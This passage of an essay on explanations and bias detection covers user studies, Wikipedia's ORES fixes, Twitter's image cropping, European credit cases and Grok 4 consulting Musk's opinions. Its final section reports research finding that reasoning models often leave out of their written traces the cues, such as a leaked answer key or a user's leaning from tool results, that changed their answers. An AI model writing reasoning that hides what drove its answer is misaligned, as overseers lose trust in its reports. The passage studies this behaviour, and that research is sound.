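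Knowing the correlation therefore seems to help, but part of the change may have another cause, because everyone had by then answered a question about fairness between genders, and no group continued without being told about the bias. The improvement in decisions also mostly offset the harm from the explanations. People who had both explanations and all the information recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but they did not approve a significantly different ratio of women to men.

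Goyal and colleagues note that US law prohibits lenders from using sex in loan decisions, so the charts in a lawful lending product would not have a bar for sex. Its users would therefore never see the kind of explanation tested in the encouraging half of this experiment.

### Asking viewers directly about bias

People are better at noticing bias when they are asked about it while looking at the explanation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw seven loan decisions and answered questions after each one, including whether the model used potentially discriminating factors. In the census data behind most versions of the model, 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for a loan. One of the seven examples showed, side by side, a man and a woman who were identical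 in every other feature but got different decisions.

The researchers compared six published ways of visualizing an explanation. Some showed the size and direction of each feature's effect, and others left viewers to infer them. LIME's bar charts had the highest average comprehension score, 41.2. Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which use curves to show how the output would change with each feature, scored 23.9. Yet people trusted the model more when they saw the curves (58.3) than when they saw the bar charts (50.2), and they perceived less bias in it (10.5 compared with 14.2).

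Across all six displays, people who understood the model better trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, each point of comprehension was linked to about 0.63 fewer points of trust. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust after controlling for perceived bias.

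Follow-up experiments tested each link separately. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redrawing the explanation so that people perceived less bias raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model was as biased as before. Choosing the display that users trust most could therefore hide the bias.

These viewers had a lot of help noticing bias, because sex was one of only five features they saw and the questions repeatedly brought up discrimination. The measure of perceived bias also included complaints that the model used unnecessary features or left out necessary ones, so a high score doesn't always mean that a viewer noticed how the model treated women.

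Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, made a closer comparison between what people perceive and what a model does. They studied models that label online comments as toxic or not, and they measured the unfairness of each output by swapping the group that the comment mentions:

unfairness = | model's score for the comment − its average score with other groups swapped in |

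If a comment about Black people gets a toxicity score of 0.80 and the same comment about white people gets 0.55, the unfairness is 0.25.

In a small part of the study, six annotators looked at explanations for 48 comments that mentioned race. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes and how easy each explanation was to interpret. The table gives the correlation between their bias ratings and the measured unfairness, where 1 means the ratings tracked the unfairness perfectly and a value around 0 means they were unrelated to it.

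| Explanation method | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size of effect only | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion, with direction | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input × gradient, size of effect only | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input × gradient, with direction | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Occlusion removes words and records how the score changes. Attention uses weights that the model computes for each word. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the comment, much as LIME does. Input × gradient multiplies each word's internal value by the model's sensitivity to that value.

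With so few comments and annotators, the ranking of the methods could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The results are still a warning, because the annotators' ratings tracked the unfairness only moderately well with the best method and not at all with the worst, even though they were told to look for racial bias and every comment named the group. The method that annotators found easiest to interpret was one of the least useful for detecting bias.

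The swap test may also make it unnecessary to read explanations. When Wang and colleagues tried to pick the fairest of several models, measuring unfairness directly on a sample of comments worked better than any explanation method. A developer can run the swap test on many inputs. A user of a finished product could try it by hand on a chatbot or a comment filter, but not on a loan application that the lender has already processed.

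### Displays of how groups fare

With a group-level display, viewers don't have to infer a pattern from single decisions. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard called FairAware, which they designed with people who work in human resources. It shows how an algorithm treats different groups of job seekers when it suggests vacancies to them. The data covered 10,000 synthetic job seekers, and the researchers built in biases by age, gender and fluency in the local language.

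For each group, the dashboard gives four measures of fairness and an overall score. One of the measures is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of the group that gets a suggestion ÷ share of the most favoured group that does

If 40% of women and 50% of men get a suggestion, the ratio for women is 0.8. People commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Another measure is the share of people whose result would change if an attribute such as gender were different. The home page lists the three groups with the most bias.

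The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial, they chose an attribute such as age or gender and named the group that suffered most from bias on it. Forty-two of the 70 (60%) answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. The 60% may slightly understate how useful the answers would be as reports, because a developer who receives the answer "gender" at least knows which attribute to check.

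HR employees did no better than job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference. Understanding of the dashboard, confidence and mental effort didn't significantly predict success, but time spent on the task did. The successful participants were also younger on average. The researchers didn't control how long people spent, so we can't tell whether more time would have helped the others or whether careful people take longer.

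On a test of how the measures and the overall score work, participants' median result was 39.6% before they used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards. People who said they understood it well tended to be already familiar with graphs, statistics or fairness measures, and they scored only slightly better on the test. Understanding didn't matter for finding the worst-off group, since the dashboard displays the groups with the worst scores and a participant could read off the answer.

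That is enough to send in a report, but not to diagnose the fault. When the researchers asked which other attributes might have influenced the bias, only 10 of the 70 used the page built for that question, and 16 called it the least helpful part of the dashboard. Choosing between measures also means judging what is fair, and Verheyden and colleagues warn that people may argue confidently for a measure they are misreading. For example, someone might take a high impact ratio for a bad sign when it is a good one.

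In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole to convicted criminals, using profiles adapted from Florida court records. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a group-level chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three parts varied.

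The researchers generated the charts randomly and balanced the recommendations to be right equally often for every group, so participants had no real bias to detect. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a warning about bias, and can't show whether they would discover bias.

Even as a test of warnings, the study is less convincing than its title suggests. The researchers calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group's accuracy was higher. The average difference shrank from one part to the next, but differences due to luck would also shrink, because each part had twice as many decisions as the one before. With eight decisions, four concern Black candidates and four concern white ones, so someone who is right about three of one group and two of the other has a gap of 25 percentage points,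 perhaps by chance. The last row of the table gives a rough calculation of the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is about as accurate as the participants were.

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendations (16) | With recommendations and bias charts (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
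| Gap expected from luck alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. But the gaps they observed are no larger than chance would produce, so this measure provides little evidence that the charts made participants fairer, or that participants were biased to begin with. Participants also agreed with the AI almost as often with the charts (57% of the time) as without them (59%).

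### Users without a dashboard

A loan officer or job applicant usually has no ranking of groups and has not been told to look for bias. Building such a ranking requires records of many decisions, along with each person's sex, age or ethnicity. The organisation that runs the system may have those records, so a dashboard like FairAware suits its own reviewers much better than the public. Software could also compute the gaps between groups and flag the large ones automatically, but people would still have to judge whether a gap is unfair and find its cause.

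The first half of the loan experiment, before anyone mentioned fairness, is the closest match to ordinary use. Participants with explanations reacted to sex but missed the college. Even they had more prompting than a bank's customers or staff would, because the questionnaire then asked them specifically about fairness between genders. Users of a real product would have to raise the subject themselves.

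Users may not need to recognise group bias to report something useful. One participant in the loan experiment, who knew that the AI was biased but not which colleges women attended, found it "hilarious" that a borrower's state and university counted for so much. Although the comment doesn't mention women, a developer who received it could look up who attends the colleges with the most negative weights, and would find the bias quickly. A feedback form that asks which factor looks wrong may therefore produce more useful reports than one that asks whether the system is biased. None of these experiments tried such a form, and it would also bring in complaints about harmless features.

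Relying on complaints to find bias would miss proxies that seem relevant to the decision. Some participants took the low scores of women's colleges as information about quality, so they would have had no reason to complain. The same may be true of the clinicians who saw bone density highlighted in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. A lender can't conclude that its model treats women fairly just because it receives no complaints about sex bias.

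## Field reports and complaints about systems in use

Complaints have led to changes in real systems, and the fullest public record of how this happens comes from Wikipedia. Volunteers write and check the encyclopedia, and for years a collection of machine-learning models called ORES helped them decide which edits to check first. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, describe several faults that editors reported and what the developers did about them. Halfaker led the project, so a developer chose these cases, but the code, training data and discussions are public.

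### Italian verbs and Basque categories

English Wikipedia gets about 142,000 edits a day, and volunteers called patrollers check them for vandalism only after they are published. At ten edits a minute, reviewing a day's edits in all languages would take about 483 hours. If a model picks out the most suspicious tenth for review, this falls to about 48 hours. The main ORES model estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, using features such as the words it added and whether the editor had an account. The ORES team never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers, who maintained 110 models for 44 languages.

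After launching the model on Italian Wikipedia, the team asked Rotpunkt, the volunteer who had requested it, to collect feedback. He set up a page where patrollers could list the model's mistakes, with a section for harmless edits that it had flagged. Within hours, he and others had spotted trends and were sorting these false positives by theme, such as corrections to the verb "to have".

A model used to detect damaging edits on Italian Wikipedia treated the word "ha" as a sign of damage, although it means "has" in Italian. The developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words because it represents laughter in English and many other languages, and most non-English Wikipedias get some vandalism in English. As a result, an edit that correctly added the missing verb to a sentence was treated as more likely to be damaging. The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list, kept "hahaha" and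 deployed a new model. They report clear improvements but give no figures.

The editors found this fault without using any explanations. One wrongly flagged correction would have looked like chance, but a group of them pointed to the verb. The editors grouped the mistakes by hand, much as SpRAy grouped heatmaps in the horse-tag study.

An explanation such as a bar chart of the model's features might even have reassured them. It would have shown that "informal words" counted against the edit, a sensible-sounding reason to suspect vandalism. Only someone who knew Italian and could see which word had triggered the feature would have objected.

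The Basque case concerned a different kind of model, one that rates the quality of articles. After the model had been in use for a year, a Basque volunteer noticed that it seemed to give too much weight to category links, which file an article under headings such as "Rivers of Spain". At the volunteer's request, the developers removed this feature from the model and retrained it. Its test scores fell slightly, but editors said its ratings now matched their own idea of quality better.

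This is expected when a shortcut is removed. Carefully written articles probably tend to have more category links, so the links help predict quality, but adding links to a poor article doesn't improve it. A developer who accepted only changes that raised the test score would have rejected the correction.

The evidence that it was an improvement is weak, though. Editors knew about the change and may have expected to like the result, and nobody seems to have asked them to compare the two versions blind. The test ratings also came from Basque editors, so the formal score also measured agreement with editors' judgement. The two results may differ because editors using the model see how a rating changes when somebody adds a few links, which a test on finished articles can't measure.

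### Scoring the same edit twice

ORES also let users test explanations for themselves through *feature injection*, which the team added after some users asked to explore the reasons behind its predictions. A user requests the score for an edit, then requests it again with only one input changed, and the two scores together form a counterfactual explanation.

In Halfaker and Geiger's example, the model gives an edit a 6.1% probability of being damaging if a registered editor made it and 8.8% if an anonymous editor made the same edit. The prediction is "not damaging" in both cases, but anonymity raises the estimated probability of damage by about 44%.

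As with any counterfactual explanation, the user has to choose the right input to change, and changing one input at a time can understate a group's disadvantage. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), a study of ORES-based filters on 23 Wikipedias, notes that ORES is also biased, to a lesser extent, against editors without user pages. A newcomer may have neither an account nor a user page, and a test that changes only whether the editor has an account would miss the penalty for lacking a user page.

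Soon after the launch, people reported that ORES was too harsh on anonymous editors. The developers investigated with feature injection, rescoring their whole set of test edits as if anonymous editors had made all of them. The model then in use, a linear support vector machine, flagged nearly every edit as damaging. An alternative model that used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, could still distinguish good edits from bad ones.

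The difference makes sense given how the two models work. A linear model adds up points for each feature of an edit, so anonymity always adds the same number. Suppose the model flags edits that reach 5 points and gives 4 for anonymity. It would then flag a harmless edit with 1 point for its text if the editor was anonymous, but not if the editor was registered. Decision trees can make the penalty depend on the text, for instance by counting anonymity only when the edit also deletes a paragraph.

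The developers were already considering switching to models of the second kind, and the complaint gave them a reason to compare the two. This is the ORES case closest to the safeguard that explainable AI researchers have in mind, although the users only suspected a problem, and the developers ran the explanation and found the weak point.

The correction was also incomplete. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, compared ORES with a new model on a week of edits from July 2022, using

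impact ratio = share of anonymous edits flagged ÷ share of registered edits flagged

ORES can be expected to flag anonymous edits more often than registered ones, because patrollers also undo them more often. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that patrollers undid about 24 in 100 anonymous edits and 3 in 100 registered ones (the exact ratio was 7.93). For ORES flags, the ratio was 20.02, so years after the first complaints, the disparity was still about two and a half times as large as in patrollers' own decisions.

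| Model | Impact ratio | AUC, all edits | AUC, anonymous edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 20.02 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| New model, with information about the editor | 9.54 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New model, without it | 3.08 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Trokhymovych and colleagues preferred the version with information about the editor because it was the most accurate overall, though its most influential feature is still whether the editor is anonymous. The version without editor information performs as well as ORES across all edits and much better on anonymous ones, so ORES's accuracy didn't require its bias. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) found a similar trade-off on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, where a simple model that ignored who the editor was had the best fairness scores.

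Trokhymovych and colleagues treat a ratio close to 7.93 as the fairest result. I would be wary of that standard if patrollers undo anonymous edits too readily, because a model that matched it would be copying their bias.

### When the fault lies outside the model

Some complaints about ORES were caused by how another program used its scores, not by the scores themselves. After the team released a damage model for Spanish Wikipedia, confused editors there began asking why ORES rated their edits poorly. The developers didn't understand the complaints until someone told them about PatruBOT, a volunteer's program that automatically undid any edit with an ORES score above a threshold, which was set far too low.

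The choice of threshold matters. With the English model, flagging every edit that scores above 0.32 catches 75% of damaging edits, but only 23% of the flagged edits are damaging. That suits a patroller who looks at each edit before acting, but a program that undid every flagged edit would remove more than three good edits for every bad one.

Spanish editors listed and checked PatruBOT's mistakes on a wiki page and agreed that the bot should stop. An administrator then blocked its account. Another program, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher threshold. No explanation of an edit's score would have revealed that PatruBOT's threshold was too low, and the people who received the complaints could not fix it. The same could easily happen at a hospital that sets its own alarm threshold for a model it has bought.

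### What replaced ORES

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, has since moved to a newer platform called Lift Wing. It scheduled ORES's web address to switch over on 25 September 2023, with a compatibility layer to pass old requests to the new platform.

The ores-legacy layer left out feature injection. In *Feature injection does not appear to work in ores-legacy*, a ticket on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, the developers wrote that their traffic data showed little use of it and asked what it was for. One contributor answered that it was useful for auditing because it let people ask "Why did I get this prediction?" A dashboard had used it to suggest improvements to students' draft articles but no longer did so. The team moved the request to its backlog.

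Traffic is a poor measure of an auditing tool's value, because one well-chosen test can lead to a better model for everyone, as the anonymity test did. But the low traffic suggests that few users will investigate a model on their own, even when the tool is free and open to all.

The newer models, called Revert Risk, predict whether other editors will undo an edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Recent Changes ORES Enabled Revert Risk Powered Filters Rollout Plan* describes a rollout that began in 2025, in which developers added filters based on one of these models to 20 wikis, including the Indonesian, Turkish and Bengali ones. An earlier Phabricator ticket, *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, lists the handling of anonymous edits as a probable obstacle to release, so developers were still dealing with anonymous editors, the subject of the first ORES complaints.

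### Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018, Twitter began using a model to choose which part of a photo to show in the timeline. The model had learned from records of where people look in pictures. It scored every part of the photo, and the software centred the crop on the point with the highest score.

In September 2020, Twitter users began posting photos in which the site's automatic crop seemed to favour white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes two examples, an image of a video call in which the crop showed a white user instead of his Black colleague, and an image of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell in which the preview showed only McConnell. The users had no explanation of the crop's choices, but they could see its outputs, and anyone could test it with another photo.

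A few striking photos can't establish a general preference, as one user pointed out at the time. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports that another user therefore ran 92 trials with pairs of lighter- and darker-skinned faces. Twitter had run its own test before launch, with 200 trials for each pair of groups. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) said that the company's analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias.

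Three researchers at the company, Yee and colleagues, then ran a larger analysis. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as differences from parity, where parity means that each of two faces has a 50% chance of being chosen:

| Comparison | Difference from parity | In favour of |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% | Women |
| Black and white people | 4% | White people |
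| Black and white women | 7% | White women |
| Black and white men | 2% | White men |

If the 4% means that the model chose the white face 54% of the time, the earlier test was too small to detect this reliably. In 200 trials, a model with no preference will often stray up to 7 percentage points from 50% by chance, so a test of that size would detect a true rate of 54% only about one time in five. With 92 trials, chance alone often produces differences of up to 10 points. The users' complaints led the company to re-examine a question it had wrongly considered settled.

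The users were right about race, but some had also reported that the model favored men, and the larger test found that it favored women. Other users had complained that it cropped photos of women to their chests or legs. In samples of 100 images of men and 100 of women, about three crops per group missed the head, and these focused on things like the number on a sports shirt. These results suggest that users' examples were useful for choosing what to test but unreliable for predicting what the tests would find.

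Yee and colleagues also identified a cause that users could not have seen in a cropped photo. The system chooses only the highest-scoring point, so even a small difference in scores decides the result. If one face scores 0.81 and the other 0.80, the system chooses the first. They call this *argmax bias*, and it can amplify a slight preference in the underlying scores.

Twitter decided to let people choose how to crop their own photos rather than try to balance the scores, partly because even a perfectly balanced model would still take that choice away from them. In March 2021 it began testing a display that showed photos of standard proportions in full on phones, and by May everyone had it. This change removed the model from most of the task, so it didn't depend on a full diagnosis.

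Outside researchers could test how Twitter's algorithm cropped images, but they could not fully check what data it was trained on. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside audit, notes that a paper from Twitter listed three public datasets as the training data, while a company blog post mentioned additional data from third parties. Twitter later released the code for its bias analysis so that others could repeat it.

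### Two people who demanded reasons for a credit decision

A rejected borrower is less able to detect bias than a Twitter user because she sees only one decision, can't test many variations of her application, and doesn't know how the lender treated other applicants. In two European cases, the affected person turned to the authorities.

One case began when the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man in Finland credit for online purchases. Its scoring method used his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* adds that the company hadn't assessed his own financial situation.

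Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman tried to settle the case and then took it to a tribunal. In March 2018, the tribunal ruled that the practice was direct multiple discrimination. It prohibited the company from repeating the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the order.

In this case, the fault became visible only when the explanation disclosed the inputs and their effects. The refusal alone was unremarkable, since lenders refuse people every day. The explanation was also easy to judge because gender was itself an input, which is the situation in which people in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues noticed bias. If the lender had used a proxy such as the applicant's college, the same kind of disclosure might have looked harmless.

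The tribunal objected to judging an individual by statistics about groups, so it didn't need to find that the score predicted badly. Accuracy tests can't detect this kind of fault. Women or Swedish speakers may really have repaid more often, in which case the model would have passed a test on new borrowers.

The effects went beyond one applicant. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* describes a separate 2019 order in which Finland's data protection authority required the company to change how it processed personal data when assessing credit, and to tell a complainant what logic the system followed and what part it played in the decision. In 2020, the country's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, drew banks' attention to the tribunal's decision and reminded them that they are responsible for lawful lending even when they buy scores from an outside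 agency.

The second case shows how hard it can be to get an explanation at all. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency resisted, and a federal court found that it hadn't explained enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but refused to enforce it because it thought the agency had done what the law required. CK challenged the refusal, and a Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the law.

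In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), the CJEU held that a person in CK's position has a right to learn, in a form she can understand, which procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, so the court in effect accepted counterfactual explanations. If a company says that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. According to the accompanying press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

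The ruling settled what companies owe people like CK, separately from any duties under the EU's AI Act, but not why the agency had rated her as it did or whether its model had a fault. It also allows explanations that are true but unhelpful. An applicant such as the Finnish man might be told, perhaps correctly, that he would have qualified with a city address, and never learn that being a woman would have had the same effect. An authority with access to the model can check for other changes that would have reversed the decision, but the applicant can't.

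### Errors, explanations and who could check them

The cases differ in what first made someone suspicious and in what later located the fault:

| Case | First clue | What located the fault | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian "ha" | Wrongly flagged edits | Grouping the errors, then reading the word list | Editors and developers |
| Basque category links | A year of using the ratings | Retraining without the feature | Developers, with editors judging the result |
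| ORES and anonymous editors | Complaints of harsh treatment | Feature injection on the whole test set | Anyone who used the service |
| PatruBOT | Good edits undone | Reading the program's code | Editors and developers |
| Twitter's cropping | Odd crops | A large test of paired faces | Anyone on a small scale, the company on a large one |
| Finnish credit score | A refusal | Disclosure of the inputs and their effects | Authorities |
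| Dun & Bradstreet | A refusal that didn't fit a good score | Nothing made public | Authorities and courts |

No user in these cases noticed a bad reason in an explanation displayed next to an output, which is how the safeguard is supposed to begin. This is partly because these products didn't display explanations, unlike a chatbot such as Grok 4, which shows its reasoning. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether displaying explanations would have helped. The cases do show that people can start the process without explanations if they see enough outputs to recognise a pattern.

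Explanations mattered more at the diagnosis stage. Feature injection located the problem with anonymous editors after a complaint had suggested where to look, much as Adebayo and colleagues recommend using explanations to confirm a suspicion. In the Finnish case, a single applicant saw only one decision and could not see a pattern of errors, so finding the problem depended entirely on disclosure.

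People with more access got results much faster. The Italian editors could see each other's examples, and the developers could change the word list themselves. CK had neither advantage, and the EU's highest court had to rule on what she was entitled to know.

### Faults that nobody reported

Field records contain only the faults that someone noticed, reported and wrote about. Halfaker and Geiger say they might never have found the problem with "ha" without the editors' feedback. Their models for other language communities may have had equally simple faults, but no one to set up a page as Rotpunkt did.

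A lack of complaints is especially weak evidence that a system works properly when affected people rarely complain. Suppose that one in 10,000 applicants whom a lender wrongly refuses complains to an authority. A lender that wrongly refuses 1,000 people then has about a 90% chance of facing no complaints. The Finnish scoring method presumably applied to many other applicants, but the tribunal's decision arose from the case of one man who was refused.

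Complaints also overrepresent some kinds of error. An editor has reason to protest when a system removes a good edit, but a vandal won't report vandalism that the system missed. People who benefit from a bias seldom report it either, and may not know about it.

To count the faults that go unreported, people have to check a sample of outputs, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The ORES team did this for the English damage model with 19,445 labelled edits. At its standard setting, the model wrongly flagged 713 harmless edits and missed 331 of the 743 damaging ones. A page for reporting false positives could eventually have collected many of the 713 wrongly flagged edits, but none of the 331 damaging edits that the model missed.

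## What chatbots' written reasoning reveals and leaves out

Unlike the products in those field cases, many chatbots display a reasoning trace with each answer, which is probably the kind of explanation most people now see. In July 2025, users of one chatbot noticed something odd in its traces, complained publicly and got a correction within days.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4 is a language model from xAI, a company Elon Musk owns. It can search the web and the social network X, and the trace it shows users lists these searches along with short notes. Soon after it came out, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested political questions.

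In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes buying a month's access to the chatbot to check whether it looked up Musk's views before answering. It did so on his first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok answered "Israel", and its trace listed a search for Musk's posts about the conflict and a note that it was looking at his views to see if they would guide the answer.

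Two other users had seen the same kind of search, but when a third asked the same question, the trace showed Grok looking for its own past statements instead, and it answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and, despite the one-word limit, produced a long answer with a comparison table. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that Grok also looked up Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

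With this much variation, a single run in which Grok didn't search for Musk's views proved little. If it searched for them half the time, one in eight users who tried three times would never have seen it do so.

To check for a hidden instruction, Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. The prompt didn't mention Musk, and it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk when asked for its own opinion because it had information about who built it and who owned that company. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

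Willison published his findings on 11 July. In a comment added to the system prompt by 13 July, xAI called the behaviour undesirable and said a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". On 15 July, the company gave a public account that largely matched Willison's guess. It also added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to base its answers on its independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

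Changing a prompt is quick, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any tendency produced by training remains. A business that used the same model with its own prompt might still have got the old behaviour. The wording of a prompt can also leave gaps. In a second post, Willison (2025) describes how xAI later added "even when asked" to a related instruction that told Grok not to search for information about its own identity.

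Neither Willison nor The Decoder reports a later test, so it is unclear whether the searches stopped permanently or whether xAI finished fixing the model.

In this case, users found the fault by reading an explanation displayed with the output, but it was unusually easy to see because the software logged the search for Musk's posts and anyone could recognise his name. If training had given the model Musk's opinions directly, it would not have needed to search, and its traces might have looked ordinary.

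### Counting what traces leave out

To measure how often a trace omits something that mattered, researchers insert a cue themselves, much as others planted a hospital tag in X-rays. The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switched to the option that the cue pointed to.
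4. Count how many traces in those cases acknowledge the cue.

acknowledgement rate = traces that acknowledge the cue ÷ answers that switched to the cue's option

If a cue changes 200 of 1,000 answers and 50 of those 200 traces acknowledge the cue, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 150 traces give reasons for a wrong answer without mentioning the cue that changed it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features to the prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers but did not appear in the explanations.

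Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long traces before answering, but these traces can also be incomplete. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two such models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer, so length and detail are not evidence that a trace is complete.

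Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and got 10,276 answers that switched because of a cue in the text. On average, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained little of the difference. The kind of cue mattered too:

| Cue pointing to the wrong answer | Answers that switched | Traces that acknowledged it |
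|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These figures are not good evidence of a large improvement since 2025. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, the acknowledgement rate was 74.8% instead of 39%, but he used blunter cues and a looser standard for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests.

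The acknowledgement rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The figures in the table come from a language model that judged whether each trace relied on the cue. Another procedure, which first looked for telltale words such as "professor", gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. Apparently nearly all of those traces mentioned the professor, but many didn't present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A mention alone may be enough for someone scanning a trace for anything odd, so the higher figure is arguably more relevant here.

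By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which gave them little reason to mention a professor. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually miss the cue.

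In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice question with a professor's opinion attached. Their cue was the user's own leaning, such as a political one, and it came from sources like emails, notes or browsing history. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the researchers check whether the model slants its answer towards what the user seems to want.

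The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which a chatbot uses to fetch files or run a search. Some versions stated the leaning in a summary, and in others the model had to infer it from the raw material. They then counted how many of the answers that followed the leaning had a trace recording a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the leaning.

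All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points to 77. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the leaning. To find how many answers follow a cue silently, the researchers calculated

silent share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those with the decision in the trace)

If half of all answers follow the cue and 40% of those have a trace that records the decision, then 30% of all answers follow the cue without a record of that decision in the trace.

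In the Grok case, the trace listed the search because the software logged it, but the traces in this experiment were least reliable in recording what a model then does with the results. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap in omissions between cues in user messages and cues in tool results. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, sometimes only because they omitted cues in the user's message more often.

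An answer can also agree with the user's leaning by coincidence. Gema and colleagues limited this by dropping cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, but they couldn't rule it out for each answer. The exact rates depended on which language model was the judge, although a second judge reproduced the main findings.

Omissions also occur when researchers haven't inserted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for these omissions on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, a chatbot might answer "yes" both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. Each trace might look reasonable on its own, and most users would ask only one of the questions.

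### Biased hiring with unbiased-sounding reasons

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a language model's reasoning can leave out the feature that led it to favor one group over another. They gave models real résumés, varied signals of race and gender such as the candidate's name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias.

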